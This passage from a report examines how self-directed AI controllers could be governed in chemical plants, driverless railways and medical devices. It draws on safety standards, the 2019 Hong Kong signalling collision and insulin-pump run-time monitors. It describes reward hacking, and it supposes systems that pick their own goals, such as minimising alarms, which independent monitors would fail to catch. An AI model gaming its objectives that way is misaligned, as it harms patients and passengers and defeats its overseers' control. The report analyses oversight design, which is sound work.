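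The trial is also weak evidence of safety by itself. By the 3/n rule, 35 days without a failure shows only that failures probably happen less than once every 12 days, and a year shows less than once every four months. The companies would need about 30 years without a failure to show by testing alone that a controller fails no more than once in ten years, the rate used in the pressure example. They could run the trial responsibly because the interlocks didn't depend on the AI being right.

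### What followed

Aramco has since installed several controllers of the same type at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They run the unit that removes acidic gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. A liquid called an amine absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the amine. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power.

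At Fadhili, the engineers again trained the controllers in a simulator, then introduced them one section at a time and left the interlocks intact. Fadhili is more demanding than Yokkaichi because several controllers act on connected equipment. The savings are smaller, perhaps because the unit was already more automated. As at Yokkaichi, no one has measured them independently.

The technology has also become easier to buy. On 19 November, Yokogawa (2026) began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with built-in AI functions. Le Fil IA says the company has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, though few of their owners will have this version yet. The AI runs inside the controller that handles the ordinary loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens. It calculates commands from a model the learning algorithm has already produced. Nothing in these deployments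 suggests that a controller rewrites its own reward.

### What the safety standards advise about AI

IEC 61508 has long discouraged some uses of AI in safety functions. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* sums up the 2010 edition as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and taking no position at SIL 1. The entry itself covers only AI for "fault correction", where software tries to repair the effects of an error. A neighbouring entry rates dynamic reconfiguration, which means rearranging a system while it runs, the same way. A company may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but it must justify the choice and get its safety assessor to agree.

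This left engineers with little guidance. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, criticised IEC 61508 for having no usable information on the subject.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024, was the first attempt to fill the gap. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical edition. It sorts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, and class II needs extra methods as well. For class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep neural networks usually belong in class II or III. The report also grades how close the AI is to the safety function, and its example scheme allows learning in use at only one level:

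| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system | No |
| B | Helps people to develop the safety system | No |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Is outside the safety function and too well separated to affect it | Possible |

A process optimiser can fall under level C rather than level D, even though it has no part in the shutdown system. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act, as happened with the column when its target changed. A company that wanted its optimiser to keep learning would have to show that nothing the optimiser learned could make shutdowns more frequent. That is difficult when the optimiser moves the same valves whose misbehaviour causes the shutdowns. The scheme is advisory, and it is debatable how it applies to simple models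 that only re-estimate a few physical parameters.

TR 5469 also warns of two problems specific to learning from experience. One is reward hacking, in which a program finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose. A camera system rewarded for detecting people might follow one person around and miss everything else. The suggested remedies include a separate system that checks whether the program has earned its reward. The other problem is exploration, in which a program tries random settings to learn what they do. This is dangerous if the program is connected to a hazardous process, which is a good reason to train it in a simulator.

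For planned updates, the report suggests that engineers write a "model change protocol" during development, setting out what could trigger a change and how they will respond. This protocol is similar to the predetermined change control plan for medical devices.

TR 5469 reserves the term "autonomy" for systems that can modify their goals or operating domain without outside intervention, control or oversight. The grading schemes in medicine and aviation have no term for a system that chooses its own goals. Yokogawa calls its product "autonomous control AI" because it works out a control method by itself, but under TR 5469's definition the product is only automated, however long it runs without help. TR 5469 gives no procedure for approving systems that meet its definition of autonomy, but it cautions that systems which acquire new functions can depart from their specification and are hard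 to validate.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps design safety functions. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

Voting on part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expected publication in early 2027. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes class I software, and class II software if it also meets the requirements of TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software, but the hardware that runs it can still have a safety integrity level.

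A neural network could therefore be used in a shutdown system under the new edition. But IEC 61508 defines a safety function by the specific hazardous event it protects against, so a network that chose a different event as its target would no longer perform the function that the assessor had approved.

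## How do railways govern driverless trains?

Railways split train control much as chemical plants split process control. One system drives the train, and a separate one keeps it from colliding or going too fast. People write the timetable and set the driving software's goals. Dozens of cities now run metros this way with no staff on board. But a protective system can also fail. In 2019, two trains collided in Hong Kong because a software update had removed a safeguard and testing had not revealed the loss.

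### From driver to no staff

The industry sorts lines into five grades of automation (GoA):

| Grade | Who drives | Who watches the track and handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver |
| GoA 1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver |
| GoA 2 | Software, between stations | Driver in the cab, who can take over |
| GoA 3 | Software | Attendant on board |
| GoA 4 | Software | Control room and automatic systems, with no staff needed on board |

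Like EASA's levels for AI in aviation, these grades measure only the power to act.

### Who drives and who protects

Before a train moves, the interlocking checks that the points (the movable rails at a junction) are locked and that no other train has a conflicting route. Automatic train protection then sets how far the train may travel, called its movement authority, and its maximum speed at each location along the way. If the train is about to exceed either limit, the protection system applies the emergency brake. Interlocking and train protection normally have to meet SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level.

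Automatic train operation is the software that accelerates and brakes the train. It can usually have a much lower safety integrity level than the protection system, because that system should catch its dangerous mistakes.

Suppose two stations are 1,500 m apart and the train speeds up and slows down at 1 m/s². The trip takes 85 seconds at a top speed of 90 km/h and 95 seconds at 72 km/h. Reaching 90 km/h takes about 56% more energy, ignoring friction and any energy recovered in braking. If the timetable allows 95 seconds, the software can save energy by staying at 72 km/h. If the train is 10 seconds late, the software can make up the time by running at up to 90 km/h, if the speed limit allows. The railway decides how much extra energy the software should use to keep trains on time.

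The software can't extend its own authority. The distance a train needs to stop is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

A train travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) needs 290 m to stop if its brakes take 2 seconds to respond and have a guaranteed braking rate of 0.8 m/s². If another train is stuck in the station ahead and the movement authority ends short of it, the protection system will brake the approaching train 290 m before the authority ends, however late that train is running.

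A self-directed version might decide to minimise energy use and run every train at 54 km/h. Each trip would take 115 seconds, and trains and platforms would fill up. The protection system would not intervene, because no train would be too fast or too close to another.

### The record of unattended metros

UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, with a total length of 1,026 km (*World Report on Metro Automation*, 2020). Rolling Stock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* gives 1,686 km for 2023, or 9% of the world's metro length. The operator RATP Dev puts the current total at over 2,300 km and thinks it could double by 2030, according to Railway PRO's *Study*. Such forecasts deserve some caution, because UITP expected in 2020 that confirmed projects would triple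 the 2018 length by 2023, but it grew by about two-thirds.

Serious accidents on driverless lines have been rare, but worldwide accident rates are harder to find than figures for line length. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire stopped a command to reverse from reaching a train's motors, and the train ran the wrong way into a buffer, injuring more than a dozen people. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an employee was driving a train manually when it hit an automatic train head-on, injuring more than 200 people. In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after becoming trapped at the platform doors of a driverless line.

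Comparing unattended lines with driven ones is a poor way to measure the effect of removing the driver. Unattended lines tend to be newer, and 85% of their stations had platform screen doors, according to older UITP figures in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. These doors prevent most falls onto the track whether or not the train has a driver. Many driven metros also have the same kind of automatic protection as unattended ones. A line that switched from driven to unattended trains would give a fairer comparison. Paris fitted platform doors along Line 1 before it withdrew the drivers, so accidents from the years with both doors and drivers could be compared with accidents since the drivers were withdrawn. But a single line would probably have too few serious accidents to show a difference.

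### The Hong Kong collision

In 2015 the MTR Corporation, which runs Hong Kong's metro, hired a joint venture of Alstom and Thales to replace the signalling on seven lines, starting with the Tsuen Wan Line. A collision happened during a night-time drill on 18 March 2019. The city's railway safety regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), investigated and published its findings in *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019).

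The new system had three computers for each zone of the line. Computer A controlled the trains, and computer B kept an identical copy of A's data so that it could take over at once. MTR had also asked for computer C in case both failed. If corrupted data had made A and B fail, copying those data to C would make it fail too, so C was meant to receive only some of the data and rebuild the rest from trackside equipment and its own database.

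According to the operator's own investigation, attached to the Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019), the contractor discovered in June 2017 that its software was copying everything to C. The next month it changed the program to leave out several kinds of data, including data on conflict zones, where tracks meet or cross and only one train may enter at a time. Because of a programming error, C never ran the routine that should have rebuilt these data. Whenever C was in control, its data lacked the conflict zone at the crossover outside Central station.

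The drill simulated a rush-hour failure of A and B, with 34 trains and no passengers. Staff shut down both computers at about 2:34 a.m. C took over and all the trains stopped, as intended. A controller then restarted them one at a time. Ten minutes later C sent two trains over the same crossover. One driver saw the other train and pressed the emergency stop, but the first train was still moving at 19 km/h when it hit the second, which was travelling at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

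### What the tests missed

Computer C had been connected since January 2018, and a year later engineers ran 30 trains with it as the standby. They had confirmed that C could take over from A and B, but no one had fully tested, in the factory or on the line, whether it would then keep trains off conflicting routes. Because all three computers ran the same program, the contractor had not repeated its simulations of that program on C. The design documents also didn't mention that the conflict zone data were no longer copied, so the test planners had no reason to look for the problem.

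The operator's panel also found that it was a mistake to let C take control with these data missing. If C had kept the trains stopped until the data were complete, the coding error would have caused a delay instead of a collision.

MTR had hired an independent safety assessor, who reported weaknesses in October 2018. In February and March 2019 the assessor warned that the system might not fully meet international standards and that the likelihood of an unsafe incident was unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor had been hired to assess passenger service, not tests, and gave no specific reason in the warnings to stop testing. One of EMSD's consultants also found that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drill.

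The operator's panel mainly blamed the contractor. EMSD accepted the panel's account of the cause, but said MTR should avoid relying too much on its contractor, especially with a non-standard design. That criticism seems fair, since MTR had asked for the third computer and had received the warnings.

The contractor replaced the software team and agreed to bring in an outside software assessor. MTR extended its own assessor's remit to tests with trains, improved its local simulator and formed a committee with the contractor to manage testing. The Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021) records a plan to open the line with only computers A and B. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026) reports that each train then ran at least 200 km of tests over 18 months. The system entered service on 15 March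 2026, almost eight years after the original target date. RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026) reports that a few trains stopped slightly out of position on the first day and that MTR kept the old signalling available as a fallback.

The July 2017 change was meant to keep one fault from disabling all three computers. It left a protective system that worked under computers A and B but not under C. No hardware had broken, so adding a fourth computer with the same program would not have helped. Any earlier evidence about how C handled crossovers would have been out of date once the program changed.

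### How Europe approves a change

On the EU's main-line railways, a company planning a change that affects safety must judge whether the change is "significant". It considers how serious a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether people can monitor it and reverse it. It also considers recent changes that were too small to count as significant by themselves, which guards against bio-creep.

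For a significant change, the company identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. It can follow an established code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk directly. If a technical failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the reference limit is one failure per billion operating hours, as in aviation. An independent assessment body reviews the work and writes a report, and the company then declares that it has controlled the hazards. A public authority may also need to authorise new or altered trains and trackside signalling.

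Metros usually come under national law instead, but often use the same technical standards. Hong Kong's contract required two of these, EN 50128 for software and EN 50129 for the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough).

Under the European criteria, the July 2017 change would almost certainly have counted as significant, because it was new and complex and its failure could cause a collision. But the company proposing a change decides whether it is significant, and an assessor can examine only what the company describes. The Hong Kong documents left out the data that mattered. A protection system that rewrote itself overnight would make this problem worse unless it also produced a complete and accurate account of each change in time for someone to assess it.

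### AI on open lines

Metros can run without a driver watching the track partly because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off it. Most main lines have level crossings, animals and trespassers. Some main-line trains do run unattended, such as the ore trains that Rio Tinto has operated in a remote part of Western Australia since 2018. But no ordinary passenger main line appears to rely on AI to detect obstacles for trains with nobody on board.

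The task is harder for trains than for cars because trains take so long to stop. By the earlier formula, a train at 160 km/h needs about 1.3 km. The system must recognise a person more than a kilometre away and work out which track they are on. *Beyond object identification* (2024) points out that the system must also decide whether an object poses a risk and calls for a response. A worker beside the line may be safe, while a child in the same place may be about to cross. If a system could choose its own goal, it might reduce delays by treating more people as harmless.

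*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes redundant detection channels for unattended freight trains. If each of two channels misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss 1 in a million. But if a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as fog or an unusual object, both miss about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

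The German project safe.trAIn set out to build a safety case for a driverless regional train on open track. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies one of the project's methods to software that finds the track in camera images. Engineers begin with a known weakness, such as wrongly labelled training images, turn it into requirements they can check, and collect evidence for each one. This makes the safety argument easier to inspect, but the example covers only one component of the train.

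Other researchers test the AI together with the controller that uses its output. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) takes this approach with software that reads signals while trains move around a yard. A simulation picks a random image that matches the train's position and the signal's state, the AI classifies it, and the controller recalculates how far the train may go. Such a test can show which misreadings would cause a dangerous movement and which would only stop the train unnecessarily.

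Rail standards give little guidance on systems that learn. EN 50128, like IEC 61508, discourages dynamic reconfiguration and the use of AI to correct faults. Its successor, EN 50716, still calls for developers to trace requirements through to tests, and it has no established route for approving a model that learns in service. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply its high-risk requirements directly to trains, but future rail rules must take those requirements into account.

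*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), also from safe.trAIn, noted that no safety standard yet described how to develop or assess safety-critical machine learning. It called for a repeated cycle of development, verification and safety assessment. Developers could use this cycle to retrain an obstacle detector on images collected in service, but they would have to assess each new version before it controlled a train, much as aviation requires for models retrained on flight data.

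## Can an independent safety layer make a self-directed system acceptable in medicine?

An independent safety layer could make some self-directed systems acceptable in drug manufacture and could limit the harm from a self-directed insulin pump, but it can't show that a treatment works. Chemical plants and railways let a complex controller act freely because a simple, separately assured system shuts down the process or brakes the train at a fixed limit. Medicine can copy this only where a safe fallback exists, harm can be detected early enough to trigger it, and someone can say where the limit should be.

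### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call this pattern run-time assurance, because it checks a system's behaviour during use instead of proving beforehand that the system will always behave well. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) sets out the parts for drones. The main controller, which may use machine learning, is the "complex function", and it may lack the usual evidence of careful development. The parts around it must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment demands. They work together as follows:

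1. An input manager checks the sensor data for errors and inconsistencies.
2. The complex function proposes an action.
3. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is heading for a limit. Its trigger threshold lies inside the limit, which leaves time to react.
4. A switch passes on the proposed action if all is well. Otherwise it gives control to a recovery function, such as a command to land.
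5. The monitor may later return control to the complex function.

The Simplex architecture is a well-known version with two controllers. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its switching rule, which in words is

action = the main controller's choice if the predicted next state is safe, otherwise the backup controller's choice.

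*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system saved a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. It continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and starts it when that path, plus a buffer, would touch the ground. The "complex function" here was the pilot, and the monitor could work without information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

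This independence makes the pattern attractive for self-directed systems. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, and ASTM likewise allows upgrades to the complex function after certification. In principle, the controller could also change its own target without invalidating the evidence for the safety layer.

However, a new target can make the safety layer intervene much more often, as happened with the chemical column that ran closer to its pressure limit. Somebody therefore has to count the interventions and withdraw any target that causes too many.

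### The fallback must work from every permitted state

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish safe states from the larger set of states that break no limit. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time. A state is safe only if the fallback, starting from there, keeps the system within its limits and brings it to a condition where it can stay. The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the system leaves the safe states.

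Stopping an insulin pump does not remove the insulin it has already delivered, which can keep lowering glucose for hours. Yang, Shahinozzaman and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of structure and formulation changes on the function of insulin products*, report that injected rapid-acting insulins start lowering glucose after 15 to 30 minutes and work for roughly three to seven hours. In adults using closed-loop pumps, the effect peaked about 79 minutes after delivery, according to *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes*.

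Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the lower limit is 70 mg/dL. The fallback is to stop the pump. Leaving aside food, exercise and the background insulin that offsets the liver's release of glucose,

final glucose = current glucose − 40 × units still to act.

| Glucose now | Units still to act | Glucose if the pump stops now | Does the fallback work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 mg/dL | 1 | 140 mg/dL | Yes |
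| 180 mg/dL | 3 | 60 mg/dL | No |
| 100 mg/dL | 0.5 | 80 mg/dL | Yes |
| 100 mg/dL | 1.5 | 40 mg/dL | No |

The glucose reading alone does not determine which rows are safe. A monitor that stopped the pump at 80 mg/dL would fail in the last row, because one unit of insulin would still be active and glucose would keep falling to 40.

The monitor has to check each dose before the pump delivers it. With a safety margin of 10 mg/dL, it would allow a dose only if

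current glucose − 40 × (units still to act + new dose) ≥ 80.

When glucose is 180 mg/dL and one unit of insulin is still active, the largest permitted dose is 1.5 units. But if the patient exercises and each unit now lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL, that dose and the active unit would together bring glucose down to 30 mg/dL. To prevent this, the monitor would have to assume the stronger effect from the start and allow only about 0.7 units.

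Meals make the limit harder to set. At 120 mg/dL with no insulin active, the rule permits at most one unit, but the patient may need six units for a large meal. The monitor must either block most of that dose and let glucose climb, or count food that the patient hasn't eaten yet. If it counts the food and the patient then skips the meal, stopping the pump won't be enough, and the patient will have to eat or drink sugar, which someone who is asleep can't do. Nobody can guarantee what a patient will eat, whereas a railway engineer can calculate a train's stopping distance from its speed and guaranteed braking rate.

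### Stopping treatment can also harm

A stopped train is usually safe, and most chemical plants can shut down. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, but it can circle in clear airspace. Many patients have no comparable safe state in which to wait.

For a person with type 1 diabetes, stopping insulin protects against low blood sugar, but within several hours it can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A pump's fallback therefore has to stop insulin for a while and then resume at a modest preset rate. If the sensor fails, the monitor has no reading to show whether the patient needs less insulin or more.

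In septic shock, blood pressure can collapse within minutes when a vasopressor stops, so the fallback has to be another treatment, such as the last dose a doctor approved. That dose may be wrong an hour later. Even a simple backup controller therefore has to treat the patient competently by itself, and it needs much the same clinical evidence as any other treatment.

A monitor also needs a measurement that changes before the damage is done. A glucose sensor provides one every few minutes. With many kinds of chemotherapy, white blood cells reach their lowest level a week or two after the dose, when it is too late to reduce that dose. Doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, can damage the heart years after treatment. Doctors manage that risk by capping a patient's total lifetime dose, and a safety layer could enforce the cap without waiting for harm to appear. This works only for dangers that people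 already understand, and nobody would yet know what limits to set for a new drug combination found by a self-directed system.

### Can one limit suit every patient?

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested how well safety carries over from one patient to another. In a simulator where a program recommends insulin doses and meals, they trained eight reinforcement learning methods, all designed to respect safety constraints, on one simulated patient per group, then tested them on others. Seven of the methods kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83% to 89% of the time in the training patients, but for only 74% to 78% in new ones. The eighth did badly in both.

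The researchers then added a "shield", a layer that forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each candidate dose. It penalises doses that would push glucose too high or below 80 mg/dL. If glucose has already fallen below 60, it blocks insulin and signals that the patient needs sugar. In simulated patients with type 2 diabetes who used pumps, the shield raised time in range by 2 to 14 percentage points, depending on the learning method. In type 1 diabetes, the change ranged from almost nothing to 8 points.

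A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often made control worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which drove glucose up again. The shield did better only when the underlying program was very poor.

These results weaken the case for a simple, separately assured monitor. The shield that worked was a neural network that adapted its forecasts to each patient, so it would need much of the validation that the safety layer was supposed to avoid. Its mathematical guarantee also depends on the accuracy of those forecasts. If the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL with 95% probability, a dose that passes the check at 80 will keep glucose above 70 with at least 95% probability. An unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecast much less reliable. The shield also only makes risky doses less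 likely, whereas a medical safety layer would have to block them.

A fixed monitor could use limits set for the most sensitive patients, but it would then undertreat many others. It might also intervene so often that people turned it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that during development of the F-16's collision-avoidance system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. An insulin monitor can't easily adopt that order, because interfering means withholding insulin that the patient may need.

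### A limit can't produce a benefit

Even a perfect safety layer would leave open the main medical question of whether the system helps patients. A car can avoid every crash by never moving, but then it never reaches its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work on run-time filtering for vehicles focuses on goals such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether each command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission, for example by reaching its checkpoints within the remaining budget.

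Doctors have no equivalent of a vehicle's map to show how today's dose will affect survival next year. If a self-directed pump chose to minimise alarms and held a patient at 175 mg/dL all day, the monitor would never intervene, because glucose would stay between 70 and 180. But an average of 175 corresponds to an HbA1c of about 7.7%, the same as in the standard-care group of the iLet trial and well above the usual goal of less than 7%.

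An alarm for poor results helps only if results arrive quickly. Suppose 80% of sepsis patients survive for 90 days under usual care, and a system's new target lowers this to 75%. Researchers would need about 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then the new target would have caused about 55 extra deaths. A trial with interim checks might stop earlier, but if the system changed its target every month, no target would stay in place long enough to be evaluated.

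Regulators and doctors often rely on earlier signs instead. In colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, randomised trials have shown that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that the two trials it reviewed didn't measure cancer cases or deaths. The adenoma findings are still useful because removing adenomas is an established way to prevent cancer. If a system invented its own early sign, someone would first have to show that improving that sign helped patients.

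### Where the pattern fits

| | Bioreactor | Insulin pump | Cancer drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Return to standard settings, or discard the batch | Stop insulin briefly, then give a preset rate | Pause or reduce treatment |
| Weakness of the fallback | Lost product, possibly a shortage | Insulin already delivered keeps working | The cancer may grow |
| When harm shows | Usually in tests before release | Minutes to hours | Days to years |
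| Limits | Tested ranges for the process | Vary with the patient, food and exercise | Known for many drugs, less so for new combinations |
| When benefit shows | At the end of a batch | Weeks to months | Months to years |

An independent safety layer fits the bioreactor best. A controller could shift its priority between yield and purity while a separate system held the temperature within 33 to 37 °C, and a laboratory could test the product before any patient received it. The process limits protect patients only if other people's clinical studies have already shown that product made within them is effective.

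In an insulin pump, a safety layer could prevent many episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, but the results of treatment would need careful checks. For cancer drugs, it could enforce dose limits, but the choice of target would still need evidence from trials. Other treatments, such as anaesthesia, fall between these two. An anaesthetic's effects show within minutes, but stopping the drug could wake the patient during surgery.

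### Could a clinician be the safety layer?

A common proposal is to let the system act and have a doctor or operator step in when something looks wrong. ASTM's standard also covers cases where a person performs the recovery function. The person must notice the problem in time, know what to do and still be able to do it.

People often miss errors when software gives them a plausible answer, a tendency known as automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

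The share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings, so these figures don't predict how often doctors miss errors in practice. But they show why it is dangerous to treat a human check as an independent layer. If an AI system errs once in 100 cases and its designers assume that a doctor catches nine errors out of ten, they will expect an error to get through in one case in 1,000. If the doctor catches only 45.5% of the errors, one gets through in about one case in 180.

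Software can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Some failures show up only across many patients, so an individual doctor can't detect them. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning model before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who later checked 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. If a system pursued a poor target, doctors could miss the problem in the same way, because each treatment decision might look reasonable while survival slowly fell.

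### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

The most discussed evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres, which Sánchez also reviews. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

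The researchers didn't assign examinations at random, so differences between patients or seasonal changes may explain some of the drop. The study also can't show whether any loss lasts.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

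| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Their higher rate afterwards almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill, partly because some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. It also used a different measure from the Polish study.

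Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations while still using AI for others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. But someone supervising an automatic system is in the Polish doctors' position, because they have to take over during routine use, without months to recover old habits.

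### Do training and better interfaces help?

Supporters of human oversight can fairly reply that these studies tested particular tools and working habits, which hospitals can improve. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), a retrospective study of only six doctors, those who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who had trained without it.

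A Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, provides better evidence. AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. Sánchez suggests that people work well with AI when they can check its output easily, for example by looking at a marked spot on an image.

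Training may not be enough to protect doctors from bad advice when the advice is harder to check. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it. Explanations can also do harm if they increase doctors' trust without helping them spot mistakes. Displays of uncertainty and links to identifiable sources look more promising.

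A target the system chose itself is hard to check, because judging whether it is right takes much the same reasoning as choosing it. A supervisor may also reject good choices. When 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, access to GPT-4 barely changed their median score (76% with it, 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. Human supervision could therefore prevent some patients from getting a better treatment.

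EASA told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and that the person in that role needs training, alerts and ways to override the system and recover. In medicine, doctors could also regularly do some of the work without AI. An automatic monitor would still have to handle anything that happens too fast for a person, much as in EASA's proposed delegated oversight. People would set the monitor's limits and review slower trends.

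### Choosing targets inside fixed limits

Under this pattern, a system could choose intermediate targets while people fixed the outcomes that matter and the limits it must respect. An intermediate target is one that the system pursues only because it is supposed to lead to such an outcome. For the insulin pump, an arrangement might look like this:

- Doctors and the patient require an HbA1c below 7%, less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL, and no decline in a quality-of-life score.
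- The system may choose a set point between 110 and 140 mg/dL, and may give priority to steadier glucose, fewer lows or fewer alarms.
- A separate monitor checks every dose, and the system can't alter the monitor's limits.
- The pump records each change of target and the reason for it.
- If the results miss the requirements after three months, the pump returns to its previous target and a doctor reviews the case.

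Because HbA1c changes slowly, the system could test only about four targets a year in each patient, even though it could adjust doses all day.

Keeping the previous target ready for use is also practical. Goodman and colleagues built something similar into their self-updating Navy classifier, which held one set of parameters in reserve. A new set could replace it only after meeting safety and performance standards. A supervisor also had to approve the change, unless the designers had disabled that requirement.

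A bioreactor controller could have more freedom. The company might require at least 4 grams of antibody per litre and no more than 4% clumping, and let the controller decide how to balance yield and purity for each batch. A cancer treatment system could suggest targets for a trial but shouldn't adopt one for a patient on its own.

Cautious critics would say that this still allows too much. A controller that searches hard for an advantage will tend to find gaps in the criteria. For example, the pump might meet all three requirements by giving more insulin and causing weight gain, which the requirements omit because nobody had thought of it. Four possible set points and three priorities make 12 combinations, and testing each in a trial as large as the iLet's would require 3,912 people. Testing only the extremes would require fewer, but it could miss a bad combination in the middle. Patients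 would also have to agree in advance to the whole range of targets, including some they might never have chosen.

An objection from the permissive side is that this arrangement stops the system from choosing targets, which might be where it is most useful. People picked health care costs as a measure of illness and 65 mmHg as a blood pressure target for everyone, and a system confined to such criteria couldn't correct them. Doctors already change intermediate targets for individual patients without a trial of every combination. A stricter rule for software could leave patients with worse care by rejecting a better choice because a machine made it.

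The system could at least report evidence against its own criteria and let people decide whether to change them. That would be slow, and some patients would miss out on improvements. But where the agreed outcome poorly measures what patients need, a monitor that relies on it can't show whether the system has found a better target or a worse one.
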